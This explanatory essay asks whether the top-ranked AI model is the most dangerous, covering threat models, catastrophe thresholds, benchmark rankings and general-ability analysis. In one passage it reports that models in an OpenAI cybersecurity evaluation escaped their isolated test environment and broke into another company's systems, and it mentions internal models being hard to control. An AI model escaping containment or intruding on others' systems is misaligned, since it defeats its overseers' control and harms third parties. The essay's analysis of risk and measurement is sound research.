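# Whether the strongest AI model on the market is the most dangerous one

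## The claim that the strongest model is the most dangerous

AI companies often announce a new model as the strongest yet, and people in the industry sometimes add that its intelligence is frightening. On 13 February 2025, Elon Musk said both about Grok 3, a chatbot his company xAI was about to release, while speaking by video link to the World Governments Summit in Dubai. According to The Tribune's *"Scary smart... Grok 3 outperforms all AI systems," says Elon Musk*, he said that in tests so far Grok 3 was "outperforming anything that's been released that we are aware of", which he called "a good sign", and that it was at times "kind of scary smart".

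Anyone can check the comparison with other models by giving them all the same tasks, and outsiders soon did. On 18 February, according to the Latin Times, an early version of Grok 3 took first place on LM Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of competing chatbots, and became the first model to pass 1,400 points there. It had lost the lead by 25 March, when Kavukcuoglu (2025) announced in *Gemini 2.5* that Google's new model had entered the same ranking in first place.

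Musk's description of Grok 3 as "scary smart" is a different kind of claim, that the model's intelligence is itself cause for alarm. He explained that Grok 3 came up with solutions a person would not anticipate. He didn't say what harm this could do or to whom, and he may have meant little more than admiration. Votes on LM Arena can't settle whether Grok 3 is alarming, and if it was alarming in February, it was still alarming after Google overtook it in March.

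People have continued to link a model's strength with its danger. CBS News reported that when xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, Musk called it "the smartest AI in the world" and described the pace of AI development as a little "terrifying". Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that by November 2026 many employees at both firms no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Their fear rests on more than the models' scores, since both companies had found the models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Musk's remark has no such evidence behind it, and without that evidence, concluding that the strongest model is alarming takes several steps that people seldom explain.

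### Models, tests and threats

A frontier model is an AI model that can do many kinds of task and is at or near the highest capability any developer has reached so far. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), instead defines it by computing power, as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, because lawmakers need a test that a company can apply before it knows how good its model will be. This test could include a mediocre model whose developer used computing power wastefully and exclude one of the most capable models if it was trained efficiently.

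A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, has 2,500 questions on subjects from the classics to quantum chemistry. A model can have more than one score on the same benchmark, depending on how it is run. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'* reported that, at Grok 4's launch, xAI gave its score as 25.4 per cent unaided, 38.6 per cent with tools such as web search, and 44.4 per cent for a version in which several AI agents work on each problem.

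A capability ranking orders models by a score, usually combined from several tests. The company Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes a well-known one, the Intelligence Index. Its October 2026 version combines nine tests in four equally weighted groups: office-type knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57 and its GPT-6.1 Sol 55, and the best Google model had 50. None of the four groups directly measures help with weapons or evasion of human oversight. Scores from different versions of the index also aren't comparable. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) put Grok 4.6 at 61 on the previous version, two points behind the leader, but this doesn't mean Grok 4.6 is better than the October leader with 58.

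Describing a model's danger requires a threat model, which is a stated path from an AI system to a particular harm. It specifies who acts, what steps they must complete, and what stops them now. A dangerous capability is a skill that would let a model, or someone using it, complete one of those steps. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pictures this as a ladder and a gate. The rungs are the resources an actor needs, such as expertise, money, materials and access, and the gate is the point at which the harm becomes feasible. AI can supply some of the missing rungs.

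In biology, help with one step does not necessarily carry over to the whole process, so the steps should be considered separately. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed multi-stage lab work. That result may not hold for later models.

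### What counts as catastrophic

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The threshold for calling a harm a catastrophe is partly a matter of choice. California's law sets it at a single incident in which a frontier model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

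Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland used a far higher threshold when they surveyed 272 experts. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*, they counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. The experts still gave 18 of the 24 listed risks at least a 10 per cent chance of reaching that level between 2025 and 2030. The death toll in this definition is 20,000 times California's, so calling a model a catastrophic risk means little unless the speaker states the threshold. California's definition fits a question about individual models better because it ties the harm to one incident and to what the model did in it.

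Most of the argument about frontier models concerns three kinds of catastrophic risk:

- Misuse, where a person uses a model to carry out a biological attack or a large cyberattack.
- Loss of control, where AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.
- Runaway automation of AI research, where AI systems do the work of improving AI, and each generation produces the next faster than people can check it.

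California's definition does not include the runaway case, which can reasonably be treated a little differently because faster research does not kill anyone by itself. It would, however, bring the skills behind misuse and loss of control sooner and leave less time to prepare for them.

### The argument in six premises

The inference from rank to danger needs all of the following.

1. The ranking orders models by real ability. Someone who denies this thinks that a high score can have another source, such as training on questions like those in the test, so that the leader may not be the most able model.
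2. That ability is general. If it is not, a lead in coding tells us nothing about skill in biology, and "the strongest model" has no single meaning. Bengio and colleagues call capabilities "jagged": in early 2026 leading systems answered expert-level science questions and still had trouble counting the objects in a picture.
3. It is the intelligence that arguments about catastrophe are about. On the opposing view those arguments concern something that question-and-answer tests may miss, for instance the power to pursue a goal over months against people who resist.
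4. More of it brings a model closer to dangerous skills. The denial is that general ability can rise while the particular skills in a threat model stay where they were, or remain far short of what the harm requires.
5. The model's tendencies and safeguards do not break the link. A critic will answer that a more able model can still do less harm, because it seldom takes harmful actions or because refusals, filters and monitoring stop the people who would misuse it.
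6. The top model on sale is the one where danger is highest. To reject this is to say that the danger peaks somewhere else, perhaps in a weaker model that anyone can download and modify, or in a stronger one that its developer has kept back.

If all six premises hold, a place at the top of a capability ranking is evidence of catastrophic risk. But someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, should give all six together only about a 26 per cent chance (0.8⁶). This calculation is too strict in one respect, because most of the premises can be partly true. For example, if a ranking tracks ability only roughly, the inference is weaker but still has some force.

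The last premise already looks doubtful. The employees in Mills's account worry about models that no customer can buy. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Buyers could not have foreseen this from a list of products on sale.

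### The best case for each side

People who treat a model's capability rank as a guide to its danger argue that useful and dangerous work overlap. Finding a flaw in a program to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. Bengio and colleagues argue that a model that can write code can produce malware as well as products, and that one that can read scientific literature can help with an attack as well as a cure. A developer that trains a model to be better at ordinary work therefore also improves its dangerous skills, even if no one intends it.

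A stronger model may be more dangerous even if it behaves better. If a new model fails half as often as the old one but does three times the damage when it fails, the expected damage goes up by half. Anthropic reasoned similarly about Claude Mythos Preview. *Excerpts and notes on mythos model card* quotes the company's description of it as both its best-aligned model and probably its greatest alignment-related risk. People also know least about the strongest model. By the time a model ranks tenth, the public has usually been using others of equal strength for months and has found many of the problems. Nobody has that experience with the top model, so it deserves attention first.

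The case against this claim is that a model's danger depends on its particular skills, its tendencies and who can use it, and that its rank is a poor guide to any of these. CSIS writes, "Models do not evenly become more dangerous across domains as they become more intelligent." General progress quickly makes models better at cyberattacks, because these take place entirely on computers and developers train models heavily on code, where they can check whether a program works. A pathogen requires materials and laboratory work, and a nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium, which no model can supply. The same gain in general ability may help a state laboratory a great deal but barely help a novice.

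Critics of this claim can cite *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models take harmful actions when they are able to. It compared models' safety scores with their LM Arena scores and found a correlation of about 0.10, with stronger models very slightly safer, so arena scores account for about 1 per cent of the variation in safety scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro, near the top of the arena, was among the models most prone to harmful actions, while Claude 4 Sonnet, which also had a high arena score, was among the less prone. Arena scores measure voters' preferences, so a better measure of ability might give a different correlation.

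*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) offers some support for the view that general ability brings dangerous knowledge with it, but much weaker support for any claim about how capable models behave. The most capable models in its biology tests often had lower safety scores. However, two of the four parts of that score are the share of hazardous questions a model gets wrong, so a capable model loses points for knowing the answers.

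Much of this disagreement depends on which models people are comparing. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar 2025)* ranks that model first of 99 on its release and 106th of 248 at a later count, when it had 144 points and the best model had 173. Over a gap that large, general ability has probably risen enough to outweigh most other differences, and the argument from overlap is at its most convincing. The argument is weak for two current models with 58 and 57 points, where a difference in safeguards or in one particular skill could easily matter more than their ranking.

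### Proof, evidence, or a reason to test first

The claim that the strongest model is the most dangerous can mean any of three things, which need very different amounts of support.

The boldest version of the claim is that a model's top rank proves it is dangerous. A single counterexample would refute this, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the top model of its day, is a good candidate. Google tested it against the company's Critical Capability Levels, which are levels of dangerous skill, set in advance, at which Google requires stronger safeguards. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the company's technical report, states that the model reached none of them, whether in weapons, cybersecurity, AI research or deception. Google was testing its own model, and a test can miss a skill that better prompting or tools would bring out. Still, anyone who claims that rank proves danger has to explain this result.

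A more modest reading is that rank is some evidence of danger. This is a claim about probabilities:

odds of danger, given top rank = odds of danger beforehand × (chance of top rank if dangerous ÷ chance of top rank if not)

Ranking first is evidence that a model has crossed a danger threshold if models that have crossed it are more likely than others to rank first. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of frontier models have crossed the threshold and that they are three times as likely as the rest to rank first. Learning that a model ranks first then raises the probability that it has crossed the threshold from 5 to about 14 per cent, so it is still more likely than not to be below it. Gemini 2.5 Pro fits this reading fairly well. Google found that it was significantly more able to help with cyberattacks than earlier Gemini models, and responded by testing more often and speeding up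 work on safeguards.

The weakest claim is that rank is a reason to test a model first. It can be right even if the fraction is only slightly above one, because testers have limited time and a missed danger may do far more harm than an unnecessary test. Microsoft takes roughly this approach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its safety framework, which uses benchmarks of general abilities such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering as "leading indicators". A deeper assessment then establishes whether a model has a dangerous capability and at what level. Microsoft leaves out benchmarks on which the best models typically score 70 per cent or more, since these have little room left to show a difference.

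California's legislators aimed their law at the "very most advanced" systems as a starting point, partly to spare smaller companies the burden. They wrote in the same text that less advanced models may also pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

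## How capability rankings are made and what they can say

The argument that the top-ranked model is the most dangerous assumes that a ranking orders models by real ability. Whether it does depends on how its makers turn a model's answers into a number. They can collect votes between pairs of answers, average the scores from several tests, or fit a statistical model to results from many benchmarks.

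### Votes between pairs of answers

Rankings based on votes between two answers, such as LM Arena's, turn the votes into ratings with Elo, a formula that chess players also use:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the ratings of models A and B, and P is the chance that a voter prefers A's answer. P is 50 per cent when the ratings are equal, 64 per cent when A leads by 100 points, and 91 per cent when A leads by 400. The people who run the ranking look for the ratings that best predict the votes they have collected.

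The Bradley–Terry model is the Elo formula written another way. It gives each AI model a strength, and the odds that A beats B are A's strength divided by B's. Doubling a model's strength doubles its odds against every opponent, which equals a gain of about 120 Elo points.

Artificial Analysis uses ratings of this kind for AA-3D, in which human graders compare interactive 3D scenes built by models. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on 10 November with 1,271 points, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 1,204 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 1,202. By the usual formula, graders would prefer Fable's scene to Sonnet's about 60 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for Fable and Sonnet don't overlap, so Fable's lead is probably real. Sonnet's two-point lead over Opus gives it a 50.3 per cent chance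 of being preferred, and their order could easily be luck.

These ratings have a clear meaning when the question is which model wins. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Bradley–Terry strength is a true scale of winning odds but not of general ability. The best chess programs never lose to a human, which would put them infinitely far ahead on this scale, yet few people would call them infinitely better at chess. Most tasks also don't involve beating another model. A model that helps someone break into a bank's network has to get past the bank's defences, and its record against other chatbots is weak evidence that it can. Voters can also reward only what they notice, and someone with no training in virology can't tell a workable laboratory protocol from a plausible one with a fatal mistake.

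### A weighted average of tests

Tests with known answers, or with experts' marking schemes, avoid some of these problems. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index averages nine such tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the contents and weights of version 5, and the last column of the table below shows which model led each test at the launch on 27 October 2026. A private test is one whose tasks or answers the testers withhold.

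| Test | What models do | Weight | Private | Leader at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 91 tasks from long office projects | 15% | Yes | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 657 business workflows across several applications | 5% | Yes | Gemini 4 Argon |
| GDP.pdf | 100 tasks that require reading a long document | 5% | No | Muse Wonder Full |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 changes to open-source software | 15% | Yes | Claude Opus 5.5 |
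| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 jobs on a computer, using typed commands | 10% | No | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 scientific research workflows | 15% | No | GPT-6 Astra |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 research-level physics problems | 10% | Yes | GPT-6 Astra |
| AA-Omniscience | 3,000 factual questions | 15% | Yes | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 questions from a revised Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | No | Claude Opus 5.5 |

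Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first overall at launch with 58 points, but it came first on only three of the nine tests, and five other models shared the remaining six. The top of the ranking has since changed. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts that model first with 65 points. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra was second in mid-November with 62 points, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60, Opus 5.5 with 59 and GPT-6 Astra with 57.

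When different models lead different tests, the overall order depends on how the tests are weighted. Suppose models A and B both score 56 in knowledge work and 56 in general questions. A scores 70 in coding and 50 in science, while B scores 56 in coding and 60 in science. If each of the four groups counts for a quarter, A leads by 58 to 57. If coding counts for 20 per cent and science for 30, with the other two unchanged, B leads by 57.2 to 57. Both sets of weights are reasonable. The order would hold under any weights only if one model led in every group.

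On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2 of its index, with Claude Fable 5.1 in first place and GPT-6 Astra second. Five days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the two were level at 53. In between, the company had replaced two tests with harder or broader ones. On one of the replacements, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra scored 59.1 per cent and Fable 5.1 scored 52.0. Because the test has a weight of 10 per cent, that difference alone gives Astra an advantage of 0.7 of a point on the index. Artificial Analysis said the changes made the tasks more realistic and harder to game, which are good reasons to change an index but have nothing to do with which model is more able.

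GPT-6 Astra's score has changed even more. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* listed it at 61 on version 4.1.1, and it then scored 53 on version 4.3 and 57 on version 5, all within two months.

### A score fitted to many benchmarks

Averaging benchmark scores is only fair if every model has been tested on every benchmark, which is impossible over several years. The tests that separated models in 2023 are too easy for those of 2026, and the older models would fail nearly all of the new tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, addresses this by estimating how hard each benchmark is. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks, and two models' scores can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as results from other models link those benchmarks.

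The formula comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

- **score** is the share of the benchmark's marks that the formula predicts for the model, from 0 to 1.
- **C** is the model's capability, the number that Epoch publishes as its ECI.
- **D** is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. A model with C equal to D should score 50 per cent.
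- **α** is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the level of difficulty.
- **σ** is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Suppose two models score 88 and 27 per cent on the same benchmark, and α is 1. Solving the formula for C − D gives C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)). This is ln(0.88 / 0.12), or about 2, for the first model and ln(0.27 / 0.73), or about −1, for the second. The first model is about two units above the benchmark's difficulty and the second is about one unit below it, so they are about three units apart.

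The capability gap implied by two scores depends on the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives slopes of 0.08 for a benchmark called WeirdML and 0.21 for another called ARC-AGI. Scores of 88 and 27 per cent would put two models about 37 ECI points apart on WeirdML but only 14 apart on ARC-AGI. Epoch estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together, looking for the values that fit the whole table of results, and then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. It publishes a range of plausible values for each of the other models. Barry writes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch's latest statistical method justifies these ranges better than the old one did.

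The formula assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, says that this is "of course not the case" but defends the assumption as the simplest one to try first. The resulting order looked sensible to people who knew the models, but a single number hides differences between them. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra an ECI of 166 and Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164. When Epoch used only software engineering benchmarks, Fable led 167 to 164.

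The formula also can't handle perfect scores, because a model would need infinite capability to reach exactly 100 per cent. Epoch therefore treats 100 per cent as 99.9. On the curve alone, with α = 1, this puts the model 6.9 units above the benchmark, whereas treating the score as 99 per cent would put it only 4.6 units above. Epoch's full method reduces the effect by allowing for noise in the scores, but *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) reports that the choice still matters.

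### Who is ahead, and by how much

An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race. The runner in second place may have lost by a fraction of a second or by a minute. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences stand for equal amounts, so going from 10 to 20 is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. A scale also needs a true zero if we want to say that one thing is twice as much as another. Celsius lacks one, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

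The Effective Altruism Forum essay argues that no existing measure supports treating AI capability as if it had an interval scale, on which the sizes of gaps can be compared. People often assume at least that kind of scale when they say that a model was a big jump or that progress is speeding up. Inferring ability from a test score depends on two links, one between the score and the skill the test measures, and another between that skill and the ability people care about. If both links are positive but imprecise, ranking by score will usually still put people in the right order of ability. Comparing the sizes of the gaps between them requires both links to be nearly exact. Someone who gets six out of ten questions right on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but nobody would say they are 50 per cent better.

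The ECI's formula produces distances between models as well as an order, but the distances depend on the choice of curve. On the logistic curve, the step from 50 to 88 per cent is twice as large as the step from 27 to 50. Statisticians also use asymmetric S-shaped curves. On one of these, the complementary log-log curve, the first step is 1.4 times as large as the second, and on its mirror image it is 2.7 times as large. All three curves keep the scores in the same order. According to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, other curves can fit benchmark data just as well as the logistic one. If each benchmark may have its own curve, the data determine only the order of the models.

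The essay's author accepts that a different curve would mostly change fine details, such as the distance between two neighbouring releases, rather than the broad picture. The benchmarks are a more serious worry. Their designers aim new tests at whatever separates the current leading models, and since 2024 many of those tests have covered mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the same skills developers have been training models in. If the tests have moved towards the models' strengths, some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may come from the tests. The author considers this explanation consistent with the data but calls the evidence far from conclusive.

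The second link can also fail for the highest-ranked models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong tested those two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the two highest ECI scores.

This argument is convincing against exact claims about size, such as that one release was twice as big an advance as another. It matters less if the aim is only to predict benchmark scores. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable 5.2 an ECI of 174, eight points above GPT-6 Astra's 166. On a benchmark where Astra scored 50 per cent, the formula predicts about 65 per cent for Fable 5.2 if the benchmark's slope is like WeirdML's and 84 per cent if it is like ARC-AGI's. Anyone can check these predictions, but there is no similar formula for converting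 eight ECI points into a change in the chance of a successful attack.

The meaning of a big jump on an index depends on which tests produced it. GPT-6 Astra gained six points on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in September's index. Part of that index, with a weight of 5 per cent, rewards models for admitting that they don't know an answer instead of guessing wrongly. Artificial Analysis found that the rate of wrong guesses fell from 92 per cent for Sol to 51 per cent for Astra, which accounts for about two of the six points. This change makes Astra more useful, but most people wouldn't picture it on hearing that a model had become much more intelligent. GPT-6.2 Astra later gained five points without improving on Artificial Analysis's separate index of coding agents.

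A one-point lead is even less informative. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks and a weight of 15 per cent, so a model that passed five more tasks would gain slightly more than a point. Before Fable 5.2 came out, the ECI ranked GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1, version 4.2 of the Artificial Analysis index ranked Fable 5.1 ahead, and version 4.3 had them level. All three rankings put both models above GPT-5.6 Sol. Large gaps in ability show up with any method, and in November Fable 5.2 led on both the ECI and the Artificial Analysis index. So the first premise is roughly true of models that are far apart, but close to useless for choosing between the top two or three.

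### What can put models in the wrong order

Even the claim that order survives measurement has exceptions, and several of them affect the top of the table most.

One is saturation, which occurs when the best models score so near the maximum on a benchmark that it no longer distinguishes them. Epoch AI explains that a very good model and an extremely good one will both score 100 per cent. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, for this reason in September. It later removed 30 of the 70 physics problems in CritPt v2 because seven frontier models had solved them on all five attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A later model can't beat the ExploitBench score, however much better it is at hacking. Epoch reduces the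 problem by including a model in the ECI only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 per cent.

Contamination can also distort a model's score. It happens when a test's questions or answers get into the model's training data, so that the score partly measures memory. Private tests make this harder, and Artificial Analysis has raised their share of its index from 20 per cent in version 4.1 to 60 per cent in version 5. The other 40 per cent still comes from public tests. If contamination raised a model's score on each of those by five points, its total would rise by two points, enough to have changed the leader in October. Even when a test is private, developers can train heavily on similar tasks, which can raise that score without making the model better at anything else.

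It is hard to tell from the scores alone when contamination has occurred. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the public Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67 per cent but scored only 34 per cent on Terminal-Bench-Science, where GPT-6 Astra had 63. Kimi may really be better at general computer work than at science, or its training may have been closer to the first test. Kimi was also the best of the open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, although Moonshot had not yet released Kimi's. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader in version 4.3 of the index and 12 points behind in version 5. The new version had harder tests and more private ones, so contamination is only one possible explanation for the wider gap. The size of the gap matters for judging danger because nobody can withdraw a model after people have downloaded it.

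The ranking also depends on how much computing each model may use per question. Most leading models have an effort setting that controls how long they work before answering. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which costs about ten times as much. The low-effort score is one point below that of Claude Haiku 5.5, a much smaller model, at maximum effort. The leaders change places on a limited budget. GPT-6.1 Sol scores 55 at $1.27 per task, while Opus 5.5 scores 35 at $0.98. Published rankings usually show every model at its most expensive setting, so a criminal with little money may get better results from the third-ranked model than from the first. A government with a large budget would not face this limit.

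The software around a model can affect its score as much as the budget does. In October 2026 EconoTimes reported that the ARC Prize Foundation had tested GPT-6 Astra on its puzzle benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with an adapter for the provider's own system. Both results are genuine. The higher one is arguably better evidence of what the model can do at its best, but comparing it with another company's result on the standard software would be unfair.

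The last problem is that developers choose which results to publish. OpenAI's launch announcement featured the 99.9 per cent, but the company gave no result for Astra on GDPval, its own set of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. Artificial Analysis ran its own version of that test and found Astra about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol, which means graders would prefer the older model's work about 56 per cent of the time. OpenAI may have had a good reason to leave GDPval out, but anyone who compared the models using only the announcement would have missed an area in which the new one was worse. The Artificial Analysis index is less exposed to this problem because Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself. The ECI draws on existing results, so an unpublished score can't lower a model's rating.

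### What the tests were chosen to measure

Even if none of these problems arose and the Artificial Analysis index put every model in the right order, it would still rank them only on the nine tests in the table. Artificial Analysis says it chose them to reflect "real-world usage today", meaning the work its readers want to buy a model for. None of the tests involves trying to take over a defended network, escape from a developer's control, or help a novice recover a virus.

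Some of the tests are more relevant to danger than others. Terminal-Bench 4.0 includes security among its seven fields of work, and the research workflows in Terminal-Bench-Science presumably require skills that a weapons scientist would also need. But a model's score is the share of all tasks it passes, so two models with the same score may have passed different tasks, and a model could rise several places without getting any better at the security ones.

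Parts of the index reward restraint. In AutomationBench-AA, a model that breaks one of a task's rules gets no marks for that task, however much of the work it has finished. Because of this rule and the marks for not guessing, up to a tenth of the total score depends on how a model behaves as well as on what it can do. A model that became more careful but no more skilled would therefore rise in the ranking.

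In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a Cyber Index, which combines three benchmarks of how well AI agents find and fix security flaws. In December it added a Safety Index, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Neither counts towards its main ranking, the Intelligence Index. Anyone who judges danger by that ranking is therefore assuming that skill at office work, coding, physics and general knowledge carries over to tasks it does not include.

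## Whether one general ability lies behind the scores

The second premise of the argument that the highest-ranked model is the most dangerous is that ability is general. If it isn't, skill on a ranking's tests doesn't carry over to other tasks. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether human ability is general, and researchers now apply their methods to AI models.

### The general factor

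In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations among all the tests a positive manifold. Spearman explained it by a single hidden quantity, *g*, or general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one dimension typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people's scores.

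Researchers can find this dimension, the general factor, with principal component analysis. They first subtract each test's average score and divide by its standard deviation, so that every test has a variance of 1. Then they find the weighted sum of the tests that varies most across test-takers, which is called the first principal component. If the tests are unrelated, no weighted sum varies much more than a single test does, but if they rise and fall together, one sum can capture most of the variation. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first.

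Here are invented scores for six models on three tests:

| Model | Maths | Coding | Biology | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 10 | −1.65 |
| B | 10 | 30 | 20 | −1.65 |
| C | 20 | 10 | 30 | −1.65 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 60 | 1.65 |
| E | 60 | 80 | 70 | 1.65 |
| F | 70 | 60 | 80 | 1.65 |

Each test has an average of 45 and a standard deviation of 26.3, and any two tests have a correlation of 0.86. Measured in standard deviations from the average, model A's scores are −0.57, −0.95 and −1.33. The tests are all equally correlated, so they get equal weights of 0.58 (the squares of the weights must add up to 1), and A's weighted sum is −1.65. This weighted sum is the first component. Its variance across the six models is 2.71, which is 90 per cent of the three tests' total variance of 3.

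When all the tests are equally correlated, the share follows directly from the correlation:

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

Here k is the number of tests and r is the correlation between any two of them. A large first component therefore only restates that the tests correlate strongly, without explaining why.

### What the scores of AI models show

AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so they have a positive manifold too. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of them, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 that the orders are unrelated. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.73 means that the model that scores higher on one benchmark also scores higher on the other in about 77 per cent of comparisons between two models. The median was only a little lower for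 benchmarks in different categories, such as maths and coding (0.68), than for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests (0.79).

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. It had complete results on 12 benchmarks for 96 configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79 per cent of the variance. Only that component was larger than would be expected from random data of the same shape, a check called parallel analysis. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) likewise found a single factor, which accounted for 75 per cent of the variance in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks.

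Other analyses suggest a larger role for separate skills. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explained only about half the variance. A second, of borderline statistical significance, gave high scores to models good at working as agents but poor at vision and advanced maths. The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models and the five that scored lowest were all OpenAI's, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch estimated many missing scores from those of similar models, so the exact shares are uncertain. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found one factor that explained almost 70 per cent of the variance and up to two more that explained more than chance would. According to Zhu, *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) extracted eight factors from 60 models and 44 benchmarks, using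 a more permissive rule for which factors to keep.

A version of the ECI from late summer 2026 has four axes instead of one: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, work as an agent, and older question-and-answer tests. It was much better than a single axis at predicting scores that its makers had held back. However, only 6 per cent of the possible scores existed, and repeated runs produced different axes until the makers added assumptions, for example that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last. The need for more than one axis is clearest when people take the same tests, because most people do almost perfectly on the abstract puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite.

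Benchmark labels are a poor guide to how many abilities the benchmarks measure. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of which measured capability. If reasoning and knowledge were distinct abilities, scores on two reasoning tests should agree more closely than scores on a reasoning test and a knowledge test. They often didn't, and a single ability predicted models' answers to individual questions about as well as two separate abilities did.

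This seems to favour a general factor, but some of the agreement between tests comes from their format. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and found that a shared format, such as multiple choice or marking by another AI model, predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject. A model that is good at matching an AI marker's preferences could do well on many tests without being better at anything that matters for an attack.

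The ADeLe Team, which developed another way to profile models, gives a deeper reason for caution. Factor analysis, a close relative of principal component analysis, detects only abilities on which the models in the sample differ. If every model has a skill, or none does, that skill explains no variation and the analysis can't find it. A general factor would therefore not reveal a skill that every frontier model has just acquired, which may be exactly what a risk assessor needs to know about. This limitation does little harm in psychology, because the structure of human abilities is fairly stable, but the population of AI models changes every few months. The team instead defines 18 abilities beforehand, rates how much of each a task requires, and compares those demands with a model's record.

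### Newer models beat older ones at almost everything

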